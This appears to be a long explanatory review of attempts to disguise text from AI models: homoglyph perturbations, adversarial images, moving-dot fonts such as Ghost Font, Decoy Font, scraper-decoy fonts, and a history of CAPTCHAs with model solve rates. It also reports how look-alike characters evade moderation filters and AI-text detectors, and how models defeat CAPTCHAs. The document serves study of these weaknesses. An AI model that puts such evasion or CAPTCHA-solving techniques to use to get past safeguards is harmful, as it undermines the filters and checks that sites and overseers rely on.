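The clearest misreadings by current chatbots come from an attempt to stop students from pasting in their homework. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) began by replacing letters in well-known exercises with look-alikes, a method some anti-scraping products also use. This mostly failed. ChatGPT and Gemini still answered correctly when nearly every character was a look-alike and people found the question hard to read. When the researchers deleted an essential word from a textbook problem, the chatbots restored it.

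The researchers then used this habit to mislead the chatbots. In a classic puzzle, the solver must measure out four gallons with an eight-gallon jug and two smaller ones. The researchers changed the eight to a six and wrote the six with a rare look-alike character. A person would see a six, but Gemini solved the original puzzle with the eight-gallon jug. In another exercise, ChatGPT ignored a disguised 7 and proved the textbook version of the statement.

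This is misreading in the full sense, because the model gave a confident answer about something the page didn't say. Alexander and colleagues succeeded with all 69 questions they tried, usually within two attempts. But they had chosen characters that the chatbots couldn't identify and kept trying until a question worked, so the result shows that such cases exist but gives little indication of how often they would arise on an ordinary web page. They also assumed without testing that people would read the digits correctly. On at least one question, ChatGPT wrote that some symbols hadn't displayed properly, which would have warned a careful student.

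Numbers are vulnerable because the rest of the sentence doesn't reveal them. If a museum replaces one letter of "Mondays" with a look-alike, a reader can still work out the word from the other letters and the rest of the notice. If it replaces the 7 in "closed on 7 May", the reader has to recognise that one character. A visitor can do this by its shape, but a model that receives only the character's code must have learned which digit it resembles. If it hasn't, it may default to whichever date was most common in its training data. The gap is small, and a developer could close much of it with a table of look-alikes such as the one the Unicode Consortium publishes.

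### Filters and detectors

Specialised classifiers do much worse than chatbots. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) reports a user study of typographic layouts in which people recognised over 86 per cent of the harmful messages, while the thirteen moderation systems tested detected under 1 per cent.

Detectors of AI-written text are similarly fragile. *SPADE* (2026) tested several of them on normal and altered texts. Binoculars, a widely used detector, caught 89 per cent of AI-written texts in their normal form, but 28 per cent after look-alike characters replaced some of the letters. The paper's own new detector fell from 84 to 18 per cent. Alternative spellings made almost no difference to either detector. The human-written texts were altered in the same ways, so a detector couldn't succeed only by flagging strange characters.

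Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and odd characters disrupt that measurement whether or not a model could work out the words. This failure also can't be contrasted with human success, because a person can read a text without knowing who wrote it.

A classifier is easier to defeat than a chatbot partly because it produces only a score. An attacker needs to push that score past a threshold, and the classifier never writes out the text, which would expose the mistake. A general model can write out the text first, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues warned their models that the posts might contain disguised characters, the share of correct decisions that survived the disguise rose by less than two points. Quality filters are often small classifiers too, so a disguise that no longer confuses a large model may still keep a page out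 of its training data.

### Altered text as a picture

In tests by Wang and colleagues, showing models a post as a picture reduced the effect of look-alike characters, but by less than might be expected. When the altered characters included look-alikes from other scripts, models kept 76 per cent of their correct decisions with the post as text and 81 per cent with it as a picture. When characters were broken into parts, models did worse with the picture, keeping 78 per cent, against 84 per cent with text. Only ten of the twelve models accept pictures, so the comparison isn't exact, but it doesn't support the idea that viewing the page as a picture solves the problem.

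Models can fail to read text when its visual shape is altered. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) reported that the accuracy of leading models of the time dropped sharply on Chinese idioms and English words that were cut up or overlaid, but that people could still read them.

Small changes to printed letters produce a different kind of error, in which the model writes the usual word instead of the one printed. *When VLMs Trust Context* (2026) used photographs of signs and labels with slightly altered spellings to test models that process both images and text. When one letter was replaced with another of similar shape, the models copied the printed spelling in 53 per cent of cases, wrote the usual word in 42 per cent, and wrote something else in 5 per cent.

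That is a failure rate of nearly half if the task is transcription. But a model that writes "Mondays" for "Mondoys" on the museum's sign has interpreted it as a visitor would, and many visitors wouldn't notice the error either. The correction does harm only when the odd spelling is deliberate, as in a shop's name.

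## Experiments on what people and models see in pictures and moving images

A picture can mislead a model even when people notice nothing odd about it. An adversarial example is a picture with a slight change to its pixels, computed to make a classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, give a wrong answer, such as "ostrich" for a school bus. Fawkes and Glaze use such changes. Adversarial examples have been studied since about 2013, and researchers' explanations of why people are harder to fool help in judging whether that difference could last.

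### Patterns that people don't use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers misclassify adversarial pictures because they rely on real patterns that people can't see. Training rewards a classifier only for right answers, so it uses any pattern that helps predict the label, not just features people recognize, such as ears and tails.

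They define a feature as a function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the product y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an opponent makes the worst allowed change to every picture. Ears are a robust sign of a cat, because nobody can remove them by changing each pixel very slightly. A faint texture that is more common in photographs of cats may be useful but not robust, and an opponent who reverses it can change the classifier's answer.

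To test this, the researchers slightly changed each photograph in a training set so that an existing classifier misclassified it, then relabelled it to match the mistake. A photograph of a dog might now be labelled "cat". To a person, the labels looked wrong. Yet a new classifier trained on this set did well on ordinary photographs with the right labels. It can't have learned what cats look like from pictures that showed dogs, so the invisible changes must have contained patterns that real photographs of cats also contain. Classifiers trained separately will probably find similar patterns, which would explain why a picture made to fool one model often fools another.

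Several research groups published replies. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even those who had doubted the result replicated and extended it. The result doesn't explain every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different cause, that networks store more features than they have room to keep separate.

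If Ilyas and colleagues are right, this kind of gap will last as long as developers train models for accuracy alone. But developers can narrow it by changing the training data. When the researchers removed most of the fragile patterns from a training set, ordinary training on that set produced a classifier that resisted small changes much better.

### People make some of the same mistakes

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether pictures changed to fool vision models also affect people. They computed the changes using models that imitated the first stage of human vision, and chose changes that fooled many different models. The changes influenced the answers of people who had only a limited time to look.

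In 2023 Guy Gaziv and colleagues fooled people with changes that researchers usually consider too small to notice. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, point out two differences from the earlier experiment. Extra viewing time didn't always help people find the right answer, and the pictures fooled people more effectively when the researchers had computed them to fool a network hardened against such changes. So pictures that fool a hardened model seem closer to the ones that fool people.

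Bartoldson and colleagues found the same thing with CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories. The best classifiers get almost all the unaltered photographs right, but their accuracy falls sharply when an opponent can change each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. The best classifier that Bartoldson and colleagues trained scored 74 per cent on photographs altered this way. They fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that this score would level off near 90 per cent however large the model and its training set became. Reaching that level by size alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

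They then showed people the altered photographs that had fooled their best classifier. From the answers, they estimated that people would also score about 90 per cent on the full altered set. In the remaining tenth of cases, the picture had changed so much that its old label no longer fitted, and people no longer saw, say, a horse. The classifier fell 26 points short of a perfect score, but about ten of those points come from pictures whose labels no longer fitted, which leaves a real gap of about 16 points.

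This study was small and used tiny pictures, and the opponent had full access to the classifier. Someone who publishes a picture on the web has no such access to a commercial model and must rely on a change computed on another model carrying over. Even so, in March 2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* still treated adversarial examples as an unsolved problem.

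### Letters made of moving dots

Some text is visible only when it moves. Suppose the museum puts up a video of randomly scattered black and white dots. The dots inside the letters of "CLOSED" drift upwards and the rest drift downwards. In a single frame, the dots inside and outside the letters have the same size, colour and density, so the letters have no visible edges. When the video plays, a visitor's brain groups the dots that move together, and she sees the word. Psychologists call this grouping common fate.

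A model that accepts video usually selects some of the frames, turns each one into vectors that describe its contents, and then relates the frames to one another. The letters can get lost at either of the first two steps. If the dots move at 120 pixels a second and the video has 30 frames a second, each dot moves four pixels between frames, so a program can find where it went. If the model takes only one frame a second, each dot moves 120 pixels between frames and is much harder to trace. Even if the model takes every frame, the vectors may record little more than "random dots" and leave out the exact positions that the model would have to compare.

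In *Time Blindness*, Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) tested this with SpookyBench, a set of 451 noise videos that hide 210 English words, 184 objects and 57 moving scenes. Six people each watched every video and identified 98 per cent of the contents, including almost 99 per cent of the words. Every model scored zero. The paper's text gives the number of models as 15, slides that Upadhyay and colleagues prepared for a 2026 conference give 17, and the results table in the current version lists 29. The models include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but most are open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Some of the Qwen models answered "clock" or "coffee cup" whatever the video contained.

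Skipped frames can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers removed frames, people's accuracy fell from about 95 per cent at 20 or 30 frames a second to 59 per cent at ten and zero at one. But the four models that took the same test scored zero at every rate.

Upadhyay and colleagues also trained two open models on 400 of the videos, and both still scored zero on videos not used in training. The researchers conclude that the models' design is at fault. The result is a rare exception to the expectation that anyone who can produce pairs of disguised and plain text can train a model to read the disguise. It is a weak exception, because 400 examples is very few and the researchers' generator can produce as many as anyone wants.

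In another experiment, the researchers used optical flow, a long-established technique that estimates how each part of a picture moves from one frame to the next, to find the borders between areas that moved differently. They then drew those borders onto the frames. Once a separate program had turned the motion into lines, GPT-4o identified 56 per cent of the words and Qwen2-VL, with 7 billion parameters, identified 51 per cent.

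Models also do badly with motion in ordinary footage. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), people named the direction of a camera's movement correctly 98 per cent of the time. Eight models scored between 14 and 24 per cent, and guessing among the six possible answers would have given about 17 per cent.

### The motion CAPTCHA

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time*, used the effect to make a CAPTCHA and tested newer models on it. Their 600 puzzles are three-second videos of dots, each with six possible answers. A third of the videos hide four-character strings, a third rotating objects, and a third people performing actions, each person drawn as a few points of light. Thirty people each tried 60 of the puzzles and got 99.6 per cent right.

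Ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted the full set in a web browser. They scored between 13.8 and 16.8 per cent, while guessing would give 16.7 per cent. On the character strings, seven of the ten had the same score, 13.5 per cent, which suggests they chose the same position in the list of answers every time. GPT-5.4 scored 20.8 per cent, slightly better than chance, when it used OpenAI's own software for operating a computer.

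A control test removed only the background dots. Seven of the ten models then identified at least 96 per cent of the character strings, so neither the letters nor the browser had been the obstacle. But no model identified more than 30 per cent of the human actions even without the background, so the models had trouble recognising the actions as well as finding them.

However, the models in the browser worked from screenshots, and neither a person nor a model could solve such a puzzle from a single screenshot. Much of the failure therefore came from the software that supplied the pictures. In a second test, Zhang and colleagues gave the models ten frames from each second of video, and the best score was 20.9 per cent. That may also have been too few frames, since people in the SpookyBench experiment could read only 36 per cent of the words at that rate. The dots in the two studies weren't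 identical, so the comparison is rough, but a fair test would have given models and people the same frames. Zhang and colleagues write that they are measuring a gap in current systems and don't claim it is permanent.

### Ghost Font

In July 2026 the designer Eric Lu released Ghost Font through his company, Mixfont. It is a program that anyone can use to make short videos of text. The user types up to 36 characters, and the program writes them in dots that move against the background.

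Lu also gave each video a faint decoy message that doesn't move, "written in Ghost Font". A model that looks for hidden text is likely to find this message first and stop looking.

Lu describes his own tests of the font in Mixfont's *Ghost Font*. Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, two of the strongest models of that summer, both reported the decoy and missed the real message. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro spent 19 minutes on a single frame and returned a message that didn't exist. Lu writes that the models struggled until he told them exactly which technique to look for. He didn't publish a success rate, and demonstrations by a product's maker are weak evidence. But Foley (2026), in *This optical illusion font was created to baffle AI*, reported that the font worked "for now", and Popular Science wrote that it also appeared to defeat AI in trials by Creative Bloq, the design site that published Foley's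 article.

Users soon reported the opposite. One wrote on a programmers' forum that he had given GPT-5.6 a recording and asked only what the recording said. The model wrote code that measured how the dots moved, drew the result as a map and read the letters from it. The user insisted that this was the text he had typed and not the decoy. Another user told Claude Fable to use an image-processing library. The model wrote a short program that shifted each frame to cancel the background's movement and subtracted it from the previous frame, which removed most of the background and left the letters.

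These reports are anecdotes, and some of them are probably wrong. Lu's demonstration page starts with the words "GHOST FONT", which also occur in the decoy, so a user whose model answered "written in Ghost Font" could easily believe the model had succeeded. The two accounts above are more convincing because they describe a method that would work on the moving dots and not on the decoy. Nobody appears to have tested Ghost Font under controlled conditions. The nearest evidence is the SpookyBench experiment with optical flow, but there the researchers supplied the calculation, while the users' models wrote it themselves.

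Nobody has measured how well people read Ghost Font either. Some forum users found the message obvious, while others saw only the decoy or got a headache. Lu concedes that it is "pretty hard for humans to read", and Popular Science called it probably useless for anyone with a visual disability. The high human scores in SpookyBench don't show how well people read Ghost Font, because that test used single words made of different dots, and its six participants knew there was something to find.

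Lu expects the gap to close, as an earlier one has. In 2013 the designer Sang Mun released ZXX, a typeface with noise and false marks over its letters, which people could read but the text-recognition software of the time couldn't. When Lu gave ChatGPT's fast version a picture of ZXX in 2026, the model read it on the first attempt.

### Decoy Font

A few days after Ghost Font, Lu released Decoy Font, which disguises text in a still picture. Each character combines two letters, one drawn as a thin, sharp outline and the other as a soft, blurred shadow. Up close, the outline stands out. From further away, or if the viewer squints, the outline fades and the shadow becomes readable. The same effect produces a well-known optical illusion that looks like Albert Einstein from nearby and Marilyn Monroe from a distance.

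Dezeen's *Decoy Font by Mixfont* (2026) describes a font whose shadow carries the message for people, while its outline is a decoy for machines. In Lu's demonstration, a picture's hidden message was "sleep early", but GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 both answered "binge shows".

The font seemed to fail almost at once. By 17 July, Dugnutt (2026) had reported in *Decoy is an ambigious font that "hides" from AI* that casual tests suggested it didn't work very well. In ray__'s discussion thread *Decoy Font*, one user told three chatbots that the picture contained a second text. GPT-5.6 found it, Gemini found part of it and Claude missed it. Another user found that Gemma, a small open Google model, read the shadow instead of the outline when he reduced the picture to 150 pixels across. Several people in the thread could see only the outline.

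The failure looked less complete in a more careful test. For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 pictures with the font and showed them at two sizes to ten people and six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The table gives the percentage of texts that each group copied without a mistake.

| Size in pixels | Layer | People | Models |
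|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 | Sharp outline | 99.7 | 80.3 to 99.7 |
| 512 × 512 | Soft shadow | 96.3 | 0 to 1.0 |
| 64 × 64 | Sharp outline | 0 | 0 |
| 64 × 64 | Soft shadow | 98.7 | 93.7 to 100 |

The models failed on the large pictures even when the instructions described both layers and told them to ignore the lines and read the shading as if the picture were blurred. With those instructions, some began to give two texts for each picture, but the second was usually made up. In a few cases they got some letters of the shadow right and guessed the rest.

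The human score may be a little high. The participants saw the pictures at both sizes, so the small version could have revealed some of the hidden words, and they could squint or lean back for as long as they liked. But a 95-point difference is far too large for these advantages to explain.

This seems to contradict the users who got the hidden text by asking for it. Some succeeded with models the researchers didn't test, such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A chatbot may also be able to run code on a picture, while the models in the study could only look at it and fill in a form. Several users tried Lu's example, with "sorry robot" in outline and "happy human" in shadow. One chatbot named the font in its answer, so it may already have had information about the example.

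But the table also shows that the font is easy to defeat. Any image program can reduce the picture to 64 pixels in a fraction of a second. This removes the fine lines, and every model then reads the shadow about as well as people do.

### Sight and calculation

Moving dots and blurred shadows exploit weaknesses in how models see. On these tests, people scored at least 96 per cent, while models scored close to zero or close to chance. That gap is much wider than any that misspellings or look-alike characters have produced in large models. Most of the models that failed were not among the strongest of late 2026, but the weakness appeared in every model family the researchers tried.

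An agent that can run programs doesn't need to see the text in its original form. It can subtract one frame from another or shrink a picture, then read the result normally. Both methods long predate language models. The agent does need the file itself, not just a few screenshots, and a reason to suspect that the text it found first isn't the real one. Lu's decoys are meant to prevent that suspicion. They can work on an agent that has never encountered the trick, but once someone has written a program that recovers the text, every other agent can use it. Forum users had posted such programs for both of Lu's fonts.

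Whether a model can see moving text hardly matters for pretraining, because scrapers mostly copy a page's code. If the museum announces its hours in a Ghost Font video, the extractor finds no sentence in the code and passes nothing on, so the model learns nothing false. An ordinary video of a printed sign would have the same effect and be easier to read. A model trained on the videos themselves might pick up the decoy, "written in Ghost Font", but that phrase would do it little harm.

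Decoy Font protects web text even less. It is a normal font file, so if the museum uses it on its website, the page's code still contains "The museum is closed on Mondays" in ordinary characters. A scraper can copy the sentence, while human visitors have to strain to read it. The museum could keep the words out of the code by publishing the sentence as a picture, but then a blind visitor's screen reader couldn't read it aloud. If the museum added a text description to fix this, the scraper could copy that.

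## What the history of CAPTCHAs shows

Websites have used CAPTCHAs for more than twenty years to protect sign-up forms, comment sections and pages their owners don't want scraped. Spammers and scrapers can earn money by passing these tests, and researchers have repeatedly measured how well people and programs do on them. No other attempt to make content easy for people and hard for machines has such a long record.

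### Distorted text

In *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security* (2003), Luis von Ahn and colleagues proposed that websites give each visitor a problem that people find easy but no known program can solve. In the most common early form, the visitor typed a short string of warped letters. Von Ahn and colleagues saw a benefit even if the test failed, since writing a program that passed it would be progress on an open problem in artificial intelligence.

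That progress came quickly. Kumar Chellapilla and Patrice Simard had some success with machine learning as early as 2004, according to *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024). Designers made the puzzles harder for programs, and many of the new ones were harder for people too. In 2013 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google reported a neural network that read the hardest distorted text in reCAPTCHA, Google's CAPTCHA service, with 99.8 per cent accuracy. *CAPTURE* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) cites a human accuracy of 33 per cent from about the same time. If both figures are right, the program was about three times as accurate as people on the hardest text.

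The gap had lasted about ten years, but distorted text stayed in use for longer. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) inspected 200 of the most popular websites for *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* and still found it on 14. A disguise can evidently stay in use long after somebody has shown how to read it. Distorted text may still stop the simplest bots, or the websites' owners may never have got round to replacing it.

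### From picture grids to scores for visitors

Google released reCAPTCHA v2 in 2014. It shows visitors a grid of photographs and asks them to click every square that contains a certain object, such as a crosswalk. Researchers' programs at first solved 68 to 71 per cent of these puzzles, and Google kept changing the puzzles. *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) found that the older kinds of program did poorly on the latest version at the time. The paper's new method solved 83 per cent, taking about 20 seconds for each puzzle.

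In 2024, Plesner and colleagues used publicly available image-recognition software to get through 100 per cent of the CAPTCHAs they tried, though often only after several grids. The program's first guess about what a picture showed was right only 82 per cent of the time. One person who solved the puzzles under the same conditions needed 3.5 grids on average, compared with the program's 2.7, a difference that could be due to chance. One person is a very small sample, but the program clearly did well enough to pass for a human visitor.

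In the same study, the program needed an average of 8.4 grids with an empty browser and 2.7 with a real user's cookies and browsing history. It was no better at recognising crosswalks in the second case. By then, the pictures mattered little, and Google was relying heavily on what it knew about the visitor. Its later system, reCAPTCHA v3, has no puzzle. It tracks how a visitor uses the website and gives the owner a risk score. Some real people have too little browsing history to get a good score, and websites often send them back to the picture grids.

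So CAPTCHAs have survived partly by depending less on content. The museum could do the same by checking its visitors before sending them a page, but then it would not need to disguise the text.

People's answers may also have helped programs catch up. According to Plesner and colleagues, companies have used CAPTCHAs to get people to label data since the days of distorted text, and some suspect that Google's many traffic pictures helped train self-driving cars. Each solved puzzle pairs a disguised item with its meaning, and a company would need pairs like these to learn the museum's spelling scheme.

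### The cost to people

Searles and colleagues paid 1,400 people to solve ten CAPTCHAs each, in the versions that real websites used at the time. They compared the results with the best figures for programs they could find in other researchers' papers.

| Type of CAPTCHA | People: seconds | People: per cent correct | Programs: seconds | Programs: per cent correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA, tick a box | 3.1 to 4.9 | 71 to 85 | 1.4 | 100 |
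| Distorted text | 9 to 15.3 | 50 to 84 | under 1 | 99.8 |
| reCAPTCHA, pictures | 15 to 26 | 81 | 17.5 | 85 |
| hCaptcha, pictures | 18 to 32 | 71 to 81 | 14.9 | 98 |
| Geetest, move a slider | 28 to 30 | not available | 5.3 | 96 |

The programs were more accurate wherever the table allows a comparison, and usually faster. The comparison is a little unfair to people, because the programs' figures come from separate studies, some of them years older, that used different puzzles. For distorted text, Searles and colleagues measured how often people who saw the same picture gave the same answer, not whether the answer was correct. Average agreement was 65 per cent, and still only 85 per cent when they ignored capitalization, although the strings in the simpler versions had just four or five characters.

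In a follow-up study, 174 of 574 paid participants left before the end. Participants who believed they were testing account forms, a situation closer to an ordinary visitor's, were more than twice as likely to leave as those who knew the study was about CAPTCHAs. Solving times also rose with age by an average of about 0.09 seconds a year, so a 70-year-old would take nearly four seconds longer than a 30-year-old.

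Blind visitors need a spoken version of a CAPTCHA, and programs can use it too. Plesner and colleagues mention a 2008 study in which programs solved up to 71 per cent of audio CAPTCHAs.

### Which puzzles still hold

By late 2025, general-purpose models could solve many kinds of CAPTCHA without special training. In *COGNITION* (2025), Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested six models on 378 puzzles of 18 types. With instructions tailored to each type, the models solved 43 per cent of the puzzles on the first attempt, and the best model, GPT-5, solved 61 per cent. The models averaged above 40 per cent on eleven of the types, most of which ask the solver to recognise or match things.

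Websites usually allow several attempts at a CAPTCHA, so a program that solves only 40 per cent of puzzles can still get through most of the time. If a program has probability *p* of solving one puzzle, and its attempts are independent, it passes at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³. That is 0.78 when *p* is 0.4 and 0.94 when *p* is 0.6.

On the easier types, each success took GPT-5 tens of seconds and cost less than ten cents. Services that employ people to solve CAPTCHAs charge roughly half a cent to two cents per puzzle, so the model wasn't necessarily cheaper. Each success on the hardest types cost ten to a hundred times as much as on the easier ones.

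Average solve rates stayed below 20 per cent for six types of CAPTCHA. In one of these, the solver turns an object to match another. Wang and colleagues regarded this type as nearly broken because GPT-5 solved half of the puzzles after seeing two worked examples. They expected the other five to be good candidates for lasting use.

Within a year, models could solve two of those five most of the time. In *CaptchaArena* (September 2026), Zhang, Fan and colleagues tested newer models on the same types of puzzle with new pictures. They also trained a small model, with 9 billion parameters, specifically on CAPTCHAs. The table shows the percentage solved on the first attempt for the six types that had been hardest in 2025.

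| Task | GPT-5 (2025) | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Small trained model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the end of a path | 15 | 88.5 | 63.0 | 20.1 | 100 |
| Click icons in a given order | 10 | 81.5 | 62.0 | 90.1 | 97.5 |
| Turn an object to match another | 0 | 22.0 | 70.0 | 94.5 | 100 |
| Click the largest area | 20 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 60.6 | 97.5 |
| Add up dice | 0 | 9.0 | 22.5 | 7.3 | 83.0 |
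| Choose every square containing an object | 30 | 9.0 | 12.5 | 10.4 | 73.5 |

The first column isn't strictly comparable with the others. GPT-5 was tested on only about twenty puzzles of each type and gave written answers, while the later models were tested on 200 of each and worked in a browser. But the rise from 15 to 88.5 per cent on the first task is probably too large to be explained by these differences. The human scores come from just two people.

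Every model in the study still failed at adding up dice and choosing squares. The models did nearly as badly at sliding a puzzle piece into place, where the best score was 44 per cent, against 99.5 for people. Over all 20 types, people solved 94 per cent, Gemini 3.5 Flash 69 per cent and GPT-5.4 49 per cent. None of these models was among the strongest available by December 2026, so the figures may already be out of date. In October, however, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *CaptchaAgent* that exact counting, continuous geometry and carrying out steps in order still caused much of the difficulty for the agents they tested.

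Training raised the small model's success rate on the puzzles from 11 per cent to 72 per cent. Much of the early failure came from the untrained model rarely pressing the submit button, not from difficulty with the pictures.

General models can also overtake specialised software. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash Preview had the highest average score on 26 CAPTCHA types from real websites, above a solver designed for exactly those types. The oblivious trainer in the facial recognition study had the same advantage.

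### Seeing the answer and giving it

Many of the remaining failures happen after the model has understood the puzzle. GPT-5 often described the right icons in the right order and then gave positions 40 to 300 pixels away from them. A model can't make this kind of error on a museum notice, which it only has to understand.

The same weakness appeared in August 2026, when *Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM* (Fehrensen and Hubler, 2026) tested three types of CAPTCHA from darknet websites. Visitors to these sites often turn off JavaScript, the code that runs in a browser, because websites can use it to track them. The sites then can't easily score a visitor's behaviour and have to rely on the puzzle itself, so these CAPTCHAs are more like published text than most.

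One type of CAPTCHA asks the visitor to click inside the only circle that has a gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time, GPT-4o 20 per cent of the time and Grok 4.20 only 10 per cent. The weaker models often picked out the right circle but misstated its position. Another type asks the visitor to turn the middle of a picture until it lines up with the rest. Gemini solved up to 70 per cent of these, and the others solved 10 per cent, about the same as guessing. The third type asks for pictures of insects. Gemini scored 100 per cent, GPT-4o 80, and Grok 90 when it reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, Grok dropped to 10 per cent, mostly because it recognised the insects but gave the wrong numbers for their squares.

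Fehrensen and Hubler used only ten puzzles of each type, so each puzzle is worth ten percentage points, but their clearest result doesn't depend on small differences. Conventional image-processing programs, with no language model, solved every circle and rotation puzzle, taking about six thousandths of a second per rotation puzzle. When the researchers gave these programs to the language models as tools, all the models solved every circle puzzle. GPT-4o and Grok also solved every rotation puzzle, but Gemini sometimes rejected the tool's correct answer and scored 80 per cent.

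Some websites check how visitors solve a puzzle as well as whether they do. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA. When only the answer counted, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90 per cent. On the eight types that could also check the movements and clicks leading to the answer, adding those checks cut its score from 88 to 24 per cent, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 45 per cent. The main results include no human score for these checks, so the checks may also reject some people. Disguised text can't use this defence, because it has no way to monitor how a reader behaves.

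Reading was the easiest task in that study. Four of the five leading models transcribed every distorted text correctly, and the fifth got 98 per cent right. The puzzles that models still fail mostly test skills other than reading.

One exception appears in Zhang and Zhou's benchmark, which covers 25 types of CAPTCHA from 31 suppliers. In one type, letters appear as an optical illusion. People read them 99.9 per cent of the time, while none of the 11 models exceeded 2 per cent. Makers of disguised text hope for a gap like this, but the evidence for it is poor. The benchmark has only 26 such pictures, and scores like 0.2 per cent aren't possible if each model had one attempt at each picture, marked right or wrong. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. On other types, scores depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question. Better instructions and a cropped picture raised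 the average score on slider puzzles from 11 to 80 per cent.

Designers can still invent tasks that current models fail. GPT-5 solved one puzzle, in which the visitor picks out an animal, more than 95 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues changed it so that the visitor had to click on each of the animal's visible eyes. GPT-5's score fell to zero, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 23 per cent. They write that people do this naturally, but they give results only for models. A click had to land within 15 pixels of the target, which might be hard for someone with a small screen or an unsteady hand. Models also failed the motion CAPTCHAs described earlier, another recent design, which the researchers did test on people.

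### How fast a gap can close

In 2024 Plesner and colleagues suggested that websites might tell people from programs with puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. At the time, people solved 80 per cent of the puzzles and the best programs solved 31 per cent.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the ARC tests, released a third version in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. In its paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reported that people could solve all the games and that the leading models scored under 1 per cent.

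In November the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted newer ARC Prize results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

Judging by those scores, a website that adopted these games as a human test in March would probably have needed a new test by November. The gap between people and machines in reading distorted text lasted about ten years, while the gap on these games mostly closed within eight months. But ARC-AGI-3 is a famous public test on which AI companies compete, and few ways of disguising text will get that much attention.

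### CAPTCHAs and published text

A CAPTCHA is in several ways easier to protect from programs than a disguised article. Each visitor gets a new puzzle, which has to work only until the visitor answers or gives up, and the website can replace a type that programs have learned to solve. An article, like the altered photographs, stays the same and has to withstand later models too. If programs learned to solve distorted text and picture grids within about ten years each despite these advantages, a similarly disguised article is unlikely to hold up better against someone trying to read it with a model.

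The designer of a CAPTCHA can also choose any task, because the task doesn't have to give the visitor any information. Adding up dice is one of the few tasks that models still fail, but the museum can't use it to tell people when it is closed.

Real words also make distorted text easier for models to read, because context helps models as well as people. In Zhang and Zhou's benchmark, the models read 84 per cent of the distorted words but only 57 per cent of the random strings of letters and digits. People read 99.8 per cent of the words and 87 per cent of the strings.

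People also tolerate more difficulty in a CAPTCHA, because they have to solve it only once to get what they came for. Spending ten seconds on five letters is a nuisance on a sign-up form, but a newspaper article that slow to read would drive almost every reader away.

However, an attacker knows that a CAPTCHA is a test. The page shows the puzzle and instructions, then reports whether the answer was right, so a program that fails can try again. A scraper that copies the wrong day from the museum's code gets no error message, so its owner has no reason to check the page. Solve rates measure what machines can read when given the task, but not how often a company would notice that there was anything to solve.

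The two also differ in how much a successful reading is worth. A spammer who passes a CAPTCHA gets an account that may well be worth a few cents, while a company building a training set gets one more page of text. At one cent a page, which is within the range that human solving services charge, checking the more than two billion pages in a typical monthly crawl by Common Crawl would cost over $20 million. A company would therefore probably use such a method only on pages it already suspected, and would need a much cheaper way to find them.

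The darknet puzzles suggest that a weak disguise can last when few people have a reason to attack it. Fehrensen and Hubler collected the puzzles from websites that were still using them, although old, simple image-processing methods could solve two of the three types every time. They don't report how many bots were already getting through, so the websites may have been less protected than their owners believed.

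## Fonts and hidden characters that give scrapers a different text

Some tools for protecting web text give programs a different text from the one people see, whereas a CAPTCHA gives both the same puzzle. These tools make the characters in a page's code differ from the letters on the screen, so a program can read every character in the code correctly and still miss what visitors saw.

Many fonts contain substitution rules as well as drawings of letters. These rules replace one sequence of drawings with another. Designers normally use them for small improvements, such as joining "f" and "i" into one neater shape, but a rule can also replace a whole word. For example, the museum's font could display "Mondays" where the page's code contains "Tuesdays".

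### ShieldFont

ShieldFont, by the Brazilian studio Seneda & Abrucio and the Danish type foundry Playtype, does this for ordinary English prose. Before publishing, the author runs the text through an encoder that replaces some words with decoys. The font's rules then turn the decoys back into the original words on the visitor's screen. Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense* repeats an example from Fast Company in which readers see "The knight rode his horse into battle" and a scraper gets "engine" in place of "horse".

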